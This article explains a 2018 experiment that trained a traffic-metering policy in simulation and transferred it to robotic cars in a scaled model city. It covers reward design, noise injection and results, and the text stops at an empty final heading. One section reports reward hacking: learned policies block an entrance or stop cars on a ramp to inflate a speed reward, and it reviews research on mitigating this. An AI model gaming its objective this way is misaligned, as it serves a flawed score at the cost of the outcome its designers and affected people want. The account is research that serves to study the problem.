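# Alexandre Bayen's group and the transfer of learned traffic control from simulation to a scaled city

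## The traffic problem, the simulator and the model city

In 2018, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Delaware trained a neural network in a traffic simulator to set the speeds of two cars approaching a roundabout. They then ran the network, without further training or adjustment, on small robotic cars in a 1:25 scale model town. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the network worked on the physical cars and cut average travel time by 5%, provided that its training had included random noise. The test matters because this kind of learning takes more trial and error than any public road could allow. A simulator allows it, but simulated cars behave more predictably than real ones.

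Kathy Jang and Eugene Vinitsky worked at Berkeley with Alexandre Bayen. CITRIS, the University of California institute he now heads, lists him as director of the Mobile Sensing Lab. Andreas Malikopoulos joined Delaware in 2017, and his Information and Decision Science Laboratory built the model town that year. Behdad Chalaki, Logan Beaver and Ben Remer were the other Delaware authors.

### Why a learned controller

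The experiment concerns mixed-autonomy traffic, in which a few automated cars drive among human-driven ones. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from two better-studied cases: automated cars are too rare to affect the traffic around them, or every car is automated and the problem is mainly coordination. The period between these two cases could last decades, because a vehicle fleet takes about 20 years to turn over.

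Even a small number of automated cars might improve traffic considerably while most drivers are still human. Human drivers brake late and hard, the drivers behind them brake harder, and a jam forms. A car that opens up a gap and brakes gently absorbs part of the disturbance. Vinitsky (2019) estimated in *Autonomous vehicles for social good* that congestion begins to ease when 3 to 4% of cars are automated. Wu and colleagues cite a field test in which one automated car among 21 human drivers on a circular track cut fuel consumption by 40%.

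Classical control theory works well for a circular track, where an engineer can write equations for how the cars move and derive a rule for the automated car from them. A junction is harder because positions and speeds change continuously but the decision to yield is all or nothing, and human drivers respond nonlinearly and with a delay. Theorists also tend to describe car-following with differential equations and intersections with queueing models, and Wu and colleagues point out that the tools for one may not work on the other. If an engineer simplifies the junction enough to solve the equations, the solution may not apply to the real junction.

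Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. It requires a fast simulator, but no one has to solve the simulator's equations algebraically. However, the resulting controller comes without a proof of stability or safety.

The case for RL depends on the presence of human drivers. Malikopoulos's group has applied classical optimal control to the same model town, including its roundabout, and Beaver, Chalaki and colleagues (2019) reported an average travel-time saving of at least 25% in *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System Using a Scaled Smart City*. But every car in their optimized test was automated and followed a trajectory planned around the others. When people drive most of the cars, a planner can't dictate when each car arrives.

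### Policy, reward and rollout

The trained controller in RL is the policy. Here it is a neural network that turns observations, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, into accelerations. The reward is a score that the designers attach to each moment of simulated driving; Jang and colleagues gave higher scores to faster traffic and deducted points for cars at a standstill. A rollout is one run of the simulation under the current policy, during which the training program records every observation, action and score. Training tries to increase the expected total

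$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. After a batch of rollouts the program shifts the network's weights in the direction that its records suggest would earn more, and starts again. The score covers all the cars in the system, automated or not, so a policy can raise it by making one car wait.

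### The simulated drivers

What a policy learns in this way depends heavily on how the other cars behave. For the human drivers Jang and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce congestion on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

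$$a_{\text{IDM}}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

$$s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration, $a$, which is 1 m/s² here. The next term subtracts more as the car's speed $v$ approaches the driver's desired speed $v_0$, nominally 30 m/s, and the exponent $\delta=4$ keeps the subtraction small until the car is close to that speed. The last term compares the driver's desired gap, $s^*$, with the actual gap, $s$. The desired gap is the standstill spacing, $s_0=2$ m, plus the distance the car covers in $T=1$ s, plus a further allowance if the car is closing on the one ahead at a speed $\Delta v$. The constant $b$, 1.5 m/s², is a comfortable rate of braking.

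A car travelling at 6 m/s behind another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its desired gap is 2 + 6 × 1 = 8 m. If the actual gap is also 8 m, the last term equals 1 and cancels the first, and the car holds its speed. At a gap of 16 m, the last term falls to a quarter, and the car accelerates at about 0.75 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at only 4 m/s, the allowance for closing adds 4.9 m, which increases the desired gap to 12.9 m. At an actual gap of 8 m, the car then brakes at about 1.6 m/s².

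The IDM describes how a car follows the one ahead but has no rule for who goes first at a merge, so the simulator has to supply one. Jang and colleagues also added a safety rule that keeps each car slow enough to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car brakes at full force, though rare crashes still occurred during merges. To imitate the variety among real drivers, they drew desired speeds at random and added a small random error to each driver's acceleration.

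### Flow and SUMO

The simulator is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program that moves each vehicle individually through a road network. Flow, the Berkeley group's software, connects SUMO to libraries of reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms. At each step, the policy receives the state of the traffic and returns accelerations for the vehicles it controls. Flow converts these into speeds and passes them to SUMO through the TraCI programming interface. SUMO then advances every car, and Flow reads the new state and computes the reward. Once enough steps have been recorded, the RL library uses the data to update the policy.

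In the roundabout experiment, each step lasted one second. That is coarse for a merge, since a car at 6 m/s travels 6 m between decisions.

### The model city

The University of Delaware Scaled Smart City (UDSSC) covers 20 by 20 feet of floor, with intersections, roundabouts and a highway with ramps printed on canvas. Graduate, undergraduate and high-school students helped to build it, according to *Andreas Malikopoulos on connected and automated vehicles*, an article in UDaily, the university's news service. *A Scaled Smart City for Experimental Validation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Stager, Bhan and colleagues, 2017) describes a fleet of 35 robotic cars, each with a 13 cm chassis, a Raspberry Pi computer and a Wi-Fi link. It gives the scale as 1:24, but later papers give 1:25. A VICON motion-capture system with eight cameras tracks each car's position to less than a millimetre.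 The city has since moved to Cornell University, and *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) lists it there under a new name.

A central computer, the mainframe, runs a separate thread for each car. It takes the car's position from the cameras, computes the speed the car should have and sends that speed over Wi-Fi to onboard electronics, which convert it into motor commands. Nobody drives the "human-driven" cars either. The mainframe computes their accelerations from the IDM, as SUMO does in the simulator. To install the learned policy, the researchers replaced the IDM with the neural network for the two lead cars and changed nothing else.

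Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, note that the UDSSC cars Stager and colleagues described carry neither cameras nor LiDAR (laser ranging) and so depend on central positioning. The policy therefore worked from far better readings than a car on a street would have. The cars around it also followed the same driving formula in simulation and in the model city. Success in the model city is evidence about motors, wheels, communication delays and road geometry, but very weak evidence about perception or real human drivers.

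Stager and colleagues found that the cars had a top speed of about 0.7 m/s, give or take 0.1 m/s depending on friction in the transmission and slight differences between vehicles. The wheel sensors were so coarse that the on-board controller averaged 25 measurements to get a usable speed reading, which slowed the car's response. A simulator includes such defects only if someone programs them. In *A Research and Educational Robotic Testbed for Real-time Control* (2021), Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues justify the model city by quoting other researchers: "the problem with simulations is that they are doomed to succeed."

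### The roundabout

The experiment used the single-lane roundabout in the southeast of the town, which has two entrances. Two platoons drove through it, each a line of cars that entered together behind one leader. The western platoon of four cars made a U-turn around the circle and left by the western exit. The northern platoon of three left by the same exit. The researchers timed the arrivals so that the two platoons would conflict.

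One RL-controlled car leads each platoon, and the five cars behind the two leaders follow the IDM. Cars cannot overtake in the single lane, so when a leader slows, its whole platoon slows. One policy sets the accelerations of both leaders, so neither has to predict the other's actions. A leader goes back to the IDM when it leaves the experimental zone.

In the baseline, all seven cars follow the IDM, including the leaders. No car slows down in advance, so the platoons meet at the merge and some cars have to brake. Accounts differ on which platoon is affected most. Jang and colleagues write that the northern cars in the simulator merged aggressively and cut off the western platoon, and they also recorded a sudden drop in the western leader's speed in the model city. Yet the model city has an explicit rule that a car at the northern entrance must wait until no vehicle on the circle is close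 enough to hit it from the side. Consistent with this rule, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), who returned to the same roundabout with larger and more variable groups in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, describe the northern cars as the ones left waiting. The effect on traffic is similar in either case, since cars that have braked hard need time and energy to regain speed.

Highway engineers avoid this kind of conflict with metering, which means slowing one stream of cars so that another can merge freely. They usually do this with traffic lights on entrance ramps. In the simulator, the policy learned to meter traffic without lights. The western leader slows early, the northern platoon goes through, and the western platoon follows.

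### From simulator to model city

Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on real hardware with no further training or tuning. Jang and colleagues copied the network's weights from the training software to a function on the mainframe, and gave that function camera data arranged exactly as the simulator's data had been. They distinguished two reasons a policy might fail at this point.

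Model mismatch is a difference between how simulated and real vehicles respond to the same command. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² for one second, a car in SUMO speeds up by exactly 1 m/s, unless it hits the speed limit. A robotic car has mass, friction and a delay between command and motion, so it reaches the new speed late or falls short of it. Metering depends on one platoon arriving just after another has cleared the merge, and these small errors can add up and make a platoon miss its slot.

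Domain mismatch is a difference between the situations and readings in simulation and those in reality. The entrances to the simulated roundabout were at slightly different angles from those in the model city. The mainframe had to convert each car's position on the floor into a distance along the simulated road. Near a junction, a small difference in geometry can cause it to assign a car to the wrong road segment. The policy might then receive a count of two waiting cars when there are three, and release the western platoon too soon.

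Roboticists already had several remedies by 2018. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, on the theory that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied 95 physical quantities, such as mass and friction, and a robot arm trained only in simulation could then push a real puck to a target (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, 2017). Pinto, Davidson and colleagues used a form of adversarial training in which a second learned agent applies disturbing forces and is rewarded when the first agent does badly (*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

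Jang and colleagues drew on these ideas but used a much simpler method, adding random errors to the policy's observations and accelerations during training. It was not obvious that this would be enough. When Tobin and colleagues tested which parts of the training method their detector needed, random noise on the images was the only one that made no difference. However, a roundabout policy works from a few dozen numbers instead of a picture, and a single wrong position or queue length may change what it does.

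## How the policy was trained in simulation, with and without noise

Jang and colleagues trained two policies, one with added noise and one without. The network, inputs, outputs and reward were the same for both.

### Inputs and outputs

Once per simulated second, the network receives a list of numbers describing the traffic. For each of the two leaders, the list gives its position, its speed and the gaps to the cars ahead and behind. For each entrance, it gives the distances and speeds of the six nearest cars and the number of cars waiting. Six is normally enough to include every approaching car, because the platoons have only four and three cars. The leader and entrance values total 34 numbers, and the list also includes the position and speed of every car already on the circle.

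Jang and colleagues chose inputs that a real road might supply. Detectors in the road surface can count waiting cars, and adaptive cruise control already measures the gap to the car ahead. The two leaders would need a radio link to share their readings.

The network's output is a pair of accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s², one for the northern leader and one for the western. More precisely, the network returns the mean and variance of a bell curve for each leader, and the program draws the acceleration from that curve. The random draws let the training algorithm compare slightly different actions in similar situations and make the better ones more likely. The program then updates the car's speed:

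$$v(t+\Delta t)=\max\left(\min\left(v(t)+a\,\Delta t,\;v_{\max}\right),0\right)$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $\Delta t$ is one second and $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s. A leader at top speed needs 15 seconds and more than 100 m to stop, so it has to start slowing long before the merge.

With two outputs, the policy can control only one car per entrance at a time. Early in training it drives badly, and new platoons may arrive before the old ones have left. The program therefore keeps a queue of leaders for each entrance, and the policy controls the first leader in each queue. The others follow the IDM until their turn comes.

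A single network for all the automated cars is practical when there are only two. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* that the number of possible combinations of observations and actions grows exponentially with the number of automated cars. They also trained policies that run separately in each car and use only that car's sensors.

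### The reward

At each step the policy earns

$$r_t=\frac{\max\left(v_{\max}\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_{i,t}-v_{\max}\right)^2},\;0\right)}{v_{\max}\sqrt{n}}-1.5\,p_s-p_p$$

where $n$ is the number of cars in the simulation and $v_{i,t}$ is the speed of car $i$. The first penalty, $p_s$, is the number of cars at a complete standstill. The second, $p_p$, is the number of cars moving at 0.3 m/s or less, including the stationary ones.

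The fraction is simpler than it looks. If $d_i$ is the amount by which car $i$ falls short of the top speed, the fraction equals

$$1-\frac{1}{v_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}$$

It is 1 when every car drives at 15 m/s and 0 when every car stands still.

This term favours equal speeds over a mixture of high and low ones, although Jang and colleagues write that it does the opposite and that they intended it to encourage platoons. Two cars at 7.5 m/s each fall short by 7.5 m/s and score 0.50. If one drives at 12 m/s and the other at 3 m/s, their average speed is the same, but the shortfalls are 3 and 12 m/s and the score is about 0.42. The score is lower because squaring gives the slow car's large shortfall more weight than the fast car's small one. A reward based on average speed would score both cases at 0.50.

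Flow's documentation describes the same function correctly, with the reward highest when all vehicles travel at the target speed. The error in the description didn't affect the training, which used the formula. The platoons didn't depend on the reward either, because the cars entered in platoons and could not overtake.

The penalties are large compared with the speed term. A stationary car counts towards both penalties and loses 2.5 points per second, while the speed term can never exceed 1. This is why metering improves the score overall. If all seven cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the score is 0.67. If the western platoon slows to 6 m/s, the score falls to 0.50. If instead one car stops at the merge while the others keep going at 10 m/s, the score falls to −1.99. One second with one stationary car therefore lowers the score as much as about 15 seconds of metering.

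Penalties this large could also, in principle, make a crash improve the score. Flow's developers kept the speed term from falling below zero so that a rollout cut short by a crash would lose the points it could still have earned. But a stationary car loses points every second, so a crash that ends the rollout would prevent further losses.

### The blocked entrance

Jang and colleagues added the penalties because, without them, earlier policies blocked one of the two entrances, which let traffic on the other route drive extremely fast. The reward did not account for the cars behind the blockage, because cars that had not yet entered the simulation had no recorded speed.

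Suppose the western leader stops where no other car can enter behind it, and the three northern cars drive at 15 m/s. With four cars in the simulation, the speed term is 0.50, compared with 0.40 if all seven cars had entered and driven at 6 m/s. If the program had counted the three excluded cars as stationary, the blockade would score 0.24, which is worse than letting every car in. The penalties reduce the blockade's score from 0.50 to −2.0 without counting the excluded cars, because the blocking car is itself stationary.

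The second penalty exists because, as Chalaki and colleagues explain, a policy penalized only for zero speed may switch to an extremely low speed. But a car moving at 0.4 m/s incurs neither penalty and still obstructs an entrance. The penalties discouraged the known form of blocking, but the reward still did not account for cars waiting outside.

Cui and colleagues studied the same weakness in Flow and proposed a different remedy. They simulated a 700 m stretch of highway with one on-ramp, where one in ten highway cars was automated, and trained policies with three rewards. The standard Flow reward they tested has the same speed term as the roundabout reward, plus a penalty for following too closely. Outflow is the number of cars that leave the road network.

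| Reward used in training | Average speed (m/s) | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.3 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.3 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Flow's standard reward | 19.0 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Outflow | 16.2 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The policy trained on average speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11% fewer cars got through than with human drivers alone. It held cars back at the entrance, where their speeds did not count. Flow's standard reward did not have this effect, although the same speed term led to a blocked entrance at the roundabout. Whether a policy holds cars back in this way evidently also depends on the road layout and the rest of the reward.

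Cui and colleagues recommend outflow as the measure of success because holding cars back eventually reduces the number that leave. Measuring outflow discourages policies from blocking entrances, but it doesn't prevent every unfair solution. Vinitsky observed that policies in another Flow task, a highway bottleneck, could greatly improve outflow by blocking a lane completely, which was unfair to the drivers in that lane.

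Researchers now use Flow's merging task to study reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained networks of different sizes to control automated cars joining a highway, and rewarded them for high average speed instead of short journeys. The smaller networks merged the cars into the highway traffic, slowing it slightly, while the larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the cars on the ramp never completed their journeys. The change came abruptly as the networks grew, so it was hard to predict from the results of small networks.

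In a second version of the task, Pan and colleagues measured speed only near the merge. This is closer to the roundabout loophole, because the reward again ignored part of the traffic. They judged nine of the 16 policies they sampled for this version to be problematic.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy on average speed alone, and it scored about 25 times worse on total commute time than a policy that imitated human drivers. They then penalized the policy for reaching situations that rarely arise under human-like driving, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp. With the best version of this penalty, commute time was about half that of the human-like policy. The standstill penalties at the roundabout are a cruder form of the same idea, since they rule out one kind of unnatural behaviour that the designers had already seen. In *Robust Optimization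 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train a policy for the worst case among all the rewards that correlate equally well with the one the designers wrote. Across five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

### The training runs

The network is small, with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units and roughly 10,000 adjustable weights. It has no memory, so each pair of accelerations depends only on the current readings, and the policy can't average out errors over several readings.

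Jang and colleagues trained the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy's behaviour can change in one update, which helps prevent a single misleading batch of rollouts from ruining a policy that already works. Chalaki and colleagues later switched to a related algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization.

Each rollout lasted up to 500 simulated seconds, and each update used a batch of 20,000 steps, which required at least 40 rollouts. After 100 updates the policy had driven for 2 million simulated seconds, about 23 days. New platoons arrived at least every 72 seconds, so training included well over 20,000 encounters at the merge.

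The discount factor, $\gamma$, was 0.999 per step, so a point earned 20 seconds later still counted for 98% of its value. Discounting therefore barely penalized a leader for giving up speed now to get a clear merge 20 seconds later.

### Adding the noise

For the noisy policy, the program altered the readings at every step before passing them to the network. It first divided each reading by its largest possible value, so that a speed of 7.5 m/s became 0.5. It then added a separate random error to each reading, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of such errors lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The program clipped any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. It likewise added an error to each of the two accelerations and clipped the result to between −1 and 1 m/s² before applying it to the car.

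Jang and colleagues are inconsistent about two details. They write in one place that normalization came after the noise, but the physical sizes they give make sense only if it came before. They also give the range of the normalized readings as both 0 to 1 and −1 to 1, which matters for readings near zero. If the lower limit is 0, clipping removes the negative errors from a stationary car's speed and leaves the positive ones, so the car appears to move at 0.6 m/s on average. The errors cancel out if the lower limit is −1.

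A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to very different amounts of noise for different quantities. The noise values in the table below come from Jang and colleagues, and dividing each value by 0.1 gives the full scale for that quantity.

| Quantity | Full scale | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 15 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Leaders' positions and gaps | 443 m | 44.3 m |
| Distances from the northern entrance | 74.3 m | 7.43 m |
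| Distances from the western entrance | 86.6 m | 8.66 m |
| Cars waiting at the northern entrance | 16 | 1.6 |
| Cars waiting at the western entrance | 19 | 1.9 |
| Accelerations | 1 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |

A car following another at 6 m/s under the IDM keeps a gap of 8 m, so the typical error of 44.3 m is more than five times the gap. From one such reading, the network can't determine whether the next car is right behind the leader or several car lengths away. At the scale of the model city, the error is about 1.8 m. The floor there is 6 m wide, and cameras locate each car to within a millimetre. The size of the error came from the normalization, not from how accurately the real equipment measured distance. In the later study, Chalaki and colleagues used different noise sizes for different inputs.

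Jang and colleagues suggest that so much uncertainty produces a policy that "plays it safe." It may also have taught the network to ignore the gap readings. The network could get an approaching leader's approximate position from the distances of the six cars nearest its entrance, since the leader should be one of them and the error in those distances is only 7 to 9 m. A leader also has little need for the gap reading when no car is close ahead. Training another policy without the gap readings would help show which explanation is right, but Jang and colleagues report no such test.

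The noise on the accelerations is mild by comparison. It changes a leader's speed by about 0.1 m/s per step, and the simulated human drivers' accelerations already had random errors of the same size. If the policy never corrected the errors, they would add up to typically put a leader about 5 m from its intended position after 20 seconds.

Training for the "noise-free" policy also included some randomness. The human-driven cars still varied in their accelerations, and the program still drew the leaders' accelerations from a bell curve. But the policy never received a false reading, and the leaders always did what it commanded. Training can narrow the bell curve until the policy acts almost predictably, but it can't reduce the injected noise.

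### Metering in simulation

Both policies learned to meter traffic, although the reward has no term for merging or giving way. In Jang and colleagues' plots of each car's position against time, the western platoon now reaches the merge after the northern one has cleared it.

Jang and colleagues don't explain why the western platoon waits even though it has more cars. The layout of the circle may be the reason. The northern platoon leaves after about a quarter of the circle, but the western platoon has to drive most of the way round before it reaches the northern entrance. Over that distance, a modest reduction in speed is enough to delay its arrival until the northern cars have gone.

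The noisy policy was harder to train, starting with a much lower reward and taking longer to improve. In their paper, Jang and colleagues call the two final rewards almost identical, but on their project page they call the noisy policy "slightly less effective." The rewards are not a fair comparison of the two policies, because the noisy policy earned its reward while the program was still corrupting its readings and accelerations. It could have scored lower even if it had learned to drive equally well. A fair comparison would run both policies in the simulator with the noise switched off.

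## What happened when the policies drove the robotic cars

In the simulator, both policies metered traffic and earned similar rewards. But in the model city, the policy trained with noise metered traffic consistently, while the one trained without noise caused collisions.

### One control step

The cameras record each car's position on the floor as two coordinates. Jang and colleagues describe how the mainframe uses these to rebuild the list of inputs that the network received in training. It computes speeds from the change in position over time, counts the cars waiting at each entrance by comparing positions with the road's boundaries, and converts each pair of coordinates into a single distance along the road.

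A Python function containing the network's weights takes this list and returns an acceleration, $a$, for each leader. The mainframe then updates the speed it wants the car to have. In its simplest form, the update is

$$v_{\text{ref}}(t+\Delta t)=v_{\text{ref}}(t)+a\,\Delta t$$

The car's motor controller adjusts the car's speed toward this reference speed. The following cars get their reference speeds in the same way, except that their accelerations come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

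The network was trained on full-size roads, so its input speeds and distances and its output accelerations need rescaling for the small cars. Jang and colleagues don't say how they did this. Dividing full-size values by 25 and leaving time unchanged would suit the hardware, since the simulated speed limit of 15 m/s would become 0.6 m/s, just under the cars' top speed. The largest acceleration would become 0.04 m/s², which is gentle even for a small motor. They also don't say how often the mainframe ran the network, which was trained to act once a second.

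### The trials and the results

Jang and colleagues ran one baseline trial, three trials with the noise-free policy and three with the noise-trained policy. For each trial, they lined up four cars outside the western edge of the experimental zone and three near the northern entrance, then released them in a fixed order.

| Case | Average speed (m/s) | Average time (s) | Maximum time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
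| Baseline | 0.26 | 15.71 | 23.99 |
| Noise-free policy | 0.22 | 15.68 | 20.62 |
| Noise-trained policy | 0.23 | 14.81 | 18.68 |

The times run from a car's entry into the experimental area to its exit, so they include waiting at the entrances. With the noise-trained policy, the western leader started more slowly than in the baseline and accelerated sharply once the northern platoon had passed. The reductions in average and maximum time were

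$$\frac{15.71-14.81}{15.71}\approx 5.7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{23.99-18.68}{23.99}\approx 22.1\%$$

Jang and colleagues give these as 5% and 22%. The noise-free policy reduced the maximum by 14% but the average by only 0.03 seconds.

Average travel time and average speed both fell, which can happen when journey times become more even. Suppose two cars each travel 4 m, one in 10 seconds and the other in 20. Their speeds are 0.40 and 0.20 m/s, so the average speed is 0.30 m/s and the average time is 15 seconds. If both cars take 14 seconds, the average time is shorter, but the average speed drops to 0.29 m/s. Metering could have a similar effect by shortening the slowest journeys and lengthening some of the fastest.

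This is only one possible interpretation, because Jang and colleagues don't discuss the fall in speed. It also assumes that they calculated a speed for each car and then averaged across cars. If they instead pooled all the speed measurements, cars that covered the same routes in less total time would have had a higher average speed.

### How the noise-free policy failed

Jang and colleagues report that cars collided and sometimes piled up under the noise-free policy, although the table alone makes it look harmless and even slightly useful. Their project page mentions pile-ups of six of the seven cars in the experiment. They had to repeat tests several times because the western leader collided with northern cars.

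Other runs failed because of bad timing. In one, the western leader slowed down as intended but let only two thirds of the northern cars through. In others, part of the western platoon got through the roundabout before the northern platoon cut off the rest. The policy also sometimes metered traffic so heavily that average travel time increased.

If the repeated tests replaced the ones that ended in collisions, the table covers only the noise-free runs that finished and makes the policy look better than it was. Jang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made, so no one can calculate a crash rate. They say only, in the abstract, that the noise-free policy "winds up crashing and only occasionally metering."

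The collisions are surprising because the model city's rule requires northern cars to yield, and Jang and colleagues don't explain them. A northern car may have entered while the western leader was moving slowly, then been hit when the leader accelerated. The rule governs only the decision to enter, so it wouldn't slow a car already on the circle.

### Why noise might have helped

On the project page, Jang and colleagues say the noise-free policy failed because it depended on exact readings and on the cars carrying out its accelerations exactly. In the paper, they suggest three ways noise could have removed this dependence.

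Noise on the accelerations kept the policy from relying on the simulator's simple physics, so it had to learn to drive well even when the result of a command was slightly off. This was a way to handle the mismatch between the simulator and the robotic cars, whose friction, mass and delay would then be another disturbance for the policy to correct.

Situations in the model city may not have matched any in the simulator, a problem called domain mismatch. Adding noise to the observations addressed this by exposing the policy to a wider range of training inputs, which was more likely to include those from the real cameras.

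Jang and colleagues also suggest that the policy learned to filter noise, which would help if readings in the model city were noisier than in the simulator. For position readings, this is the least convincing of the three explanations, because the training noise was far larger than any error from the cameras.

Calculating speed from positions magnifies small errors. If two positions recorded 0.01 seconds apart are off by half a millimetre relative to each other, the calculated speed is wrong by 0.05 m/s. At full scale that is 1.25 m/s, close to the 1.5 m/s used in training. Beaver and colleagues, who recorded positions 100 times a second in the same city, had to discard impossible speeds that arose when something blocked the cameras' view, and then averaged the rest over 0.45 seconds. Whether the roundabout policy received noisy speeds depends on the time between readings and any smoothing,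 and Jang and colleagues specify neither.

### Is a small amount of noise enough?

Jang and colleagues conclude from the experiment that "small amounts of noise" in observations and actions may be enough for zero-shot transfer in robots that don't rely on vision and have only a few actions to choose. "Small" describes the noise on the accelerations, but not a 44 m error in a car's position.

The model city's precise cameras and feedback control also made transfer easier. The feedback control corrected much of the difference between simulated and real cars before it could affect the policy. In Beaver and colleagues' experiment, each car compared its position with the intended one 50 times a second and adjusted its motor to correct the error. The mismatch between simulation and reality is much smaller for a policy that only chooses a reference speed for such a car than for one that controls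 the motor directly.

Jang and colleagues call the test "relatively limited." The cars always started from the same line-up, so the trials were mostly deterministic, and any variation came from the robotic cars or the policy's random choice of accelerations. Three successful trials show that the policy could repeat one manoeuvre, but they reveal little about how it would perform if a platoon arrived late or had an extra car. Jang and colleagues point out in the policy's favour that they had not trained it on this starting arrangement.

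They also did not test the two kinds of noise separately, but they write that the results confirm that randomization improved the transfer. The difference between the two policies was large, but each case involved a single trained network. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce policies that drive differently, so a stronger test would train several networks with noise and several without. Chalaki and colleagues later showed the need for caution when they ran a newly trained noise-free policy 32 times in the same city without a crash.

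The 5% saving amounts to 0.9 seconds per car. It is uncertain because Jang and colleagues ran the baseline only once, so there is no way to tell how much the average varies from run to run. The 22% saving depends on the slowest car in each trial, so one badly timed merge in the baseline could account for much of it.

Jang and colleagues leave it to later work to determine whether transfer needs both kinds of noise, what size and type of noise work best, and whether adversarial noise or more selective randomization would do better.

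### Random errors and lasting errors

During training, the program drew a new error at every step, independent of the last one, so an acceleration that was too high one second was as likely to be too low as too high the next. Most hardware faults, such as a worn gearbox or a slow radio link, instead cause an error in the same direction for the whole journey.

Over $n$ steps, independent errors partly cancel, while lasting ones add up. If each independent error in acceleration has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the lasting error is $b$, the errors in speed grow as

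$$\sigma\,\Delta t\,\sqrt{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\,\Delta t\,n$$

With $\sigma$ and $b$ both equal to 0.1 m/s², the typical speed error after 20 one-second steps is 0.45 m/s if the errors are independent and 2 m/s if the error is lasting. The car ends up about 5 m from its intended position in the first case and about 20 m in the second. These figures assume that nothing corrects the car.

A delay also causes a lasting error in the car's position. If the western leader has to slow from 10 to 6 m/s and responds a second late, it travels 4 m further than planned before it settles at the lower speed. It makes the same error on every approach, which always brings it to the merge too early.

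When Peng and colleagues trained their robot arm, they chose values for mass, friction and damping at the start of each practice run and kept them fixed until it ended, but changed the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. A policy with a memory can adapt to the fixed values. If the arm keeps moving less than expected, which suggests that the arm is heavy or stiff, the policy can push harder. The roundabout policy had no memory, so it could not have learned to adapt this way even if Jang and colleagues had varied the cars' friction.

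Independent noise can still prepare a policy for lasting errors, because several random errors in the same direction will sometimes leave a simulated car well behind its intended position, just as friction would. A policy that has learned to recover from that position can do so regardless of the cause.

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) provide the best evidence for this in *Crossing the Gap*. They trained a robot arm in simulation to reach a point, push a puck and slide an object across a tilting plate. In one version they varied the physical parameters, as Peng and colleagues had done. In another they kept the parameters fixed and applied random forces, averaging zero, at every step. The table shows how often policies without memory succeeded on the real arm.

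| Randomness in training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Physical parameters, delays and noise | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% |

Random forces worked at least as well as varied parameters in every task, and took hours to set up instead of days. Policies with a memory mostly did worse, perhaps because each attempt was too short for them to learn much about the arm. Valassakis and colleagues also explain that a policy without a memory becomes cautious because it can't determine how the robot will respond, so its best option is small movements that it can recover from. This fits Jang and colleagues' remark that their noisy policy was cautious.

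The results support adding noise to actions more than to observations. Adding observation noise and delays to the random forces lowered the success rate in all three tasks, although Valassakis and colleagues suspect that better tuning would have helped. On the sliding task, the extra noise made the policy less likely to drop the object but left it unable to reach the target. Each sliding result comes from only seven attempts, so the 14% success rate represents a single success.

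Before adding any forces, Valassakis and colleagues also adjusted the simulated arm until it responded to commands like the real one. For the roundabout, Jang and colleagues matched the speed and acceleration limits to the model city, but they don't report adjusting how the simulated cars responded to commands, so their noise had to make up for the whole mismatch.

Independent noise is least likely to help with delay. A policy trained to recover from errors will correct for a late response, but the correction will also arrive late. If the policy reacts strongly, it may overshoot and have to correct again. It could learn to react more gently only if the simulator included the delay.

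### What roboticists now recommend

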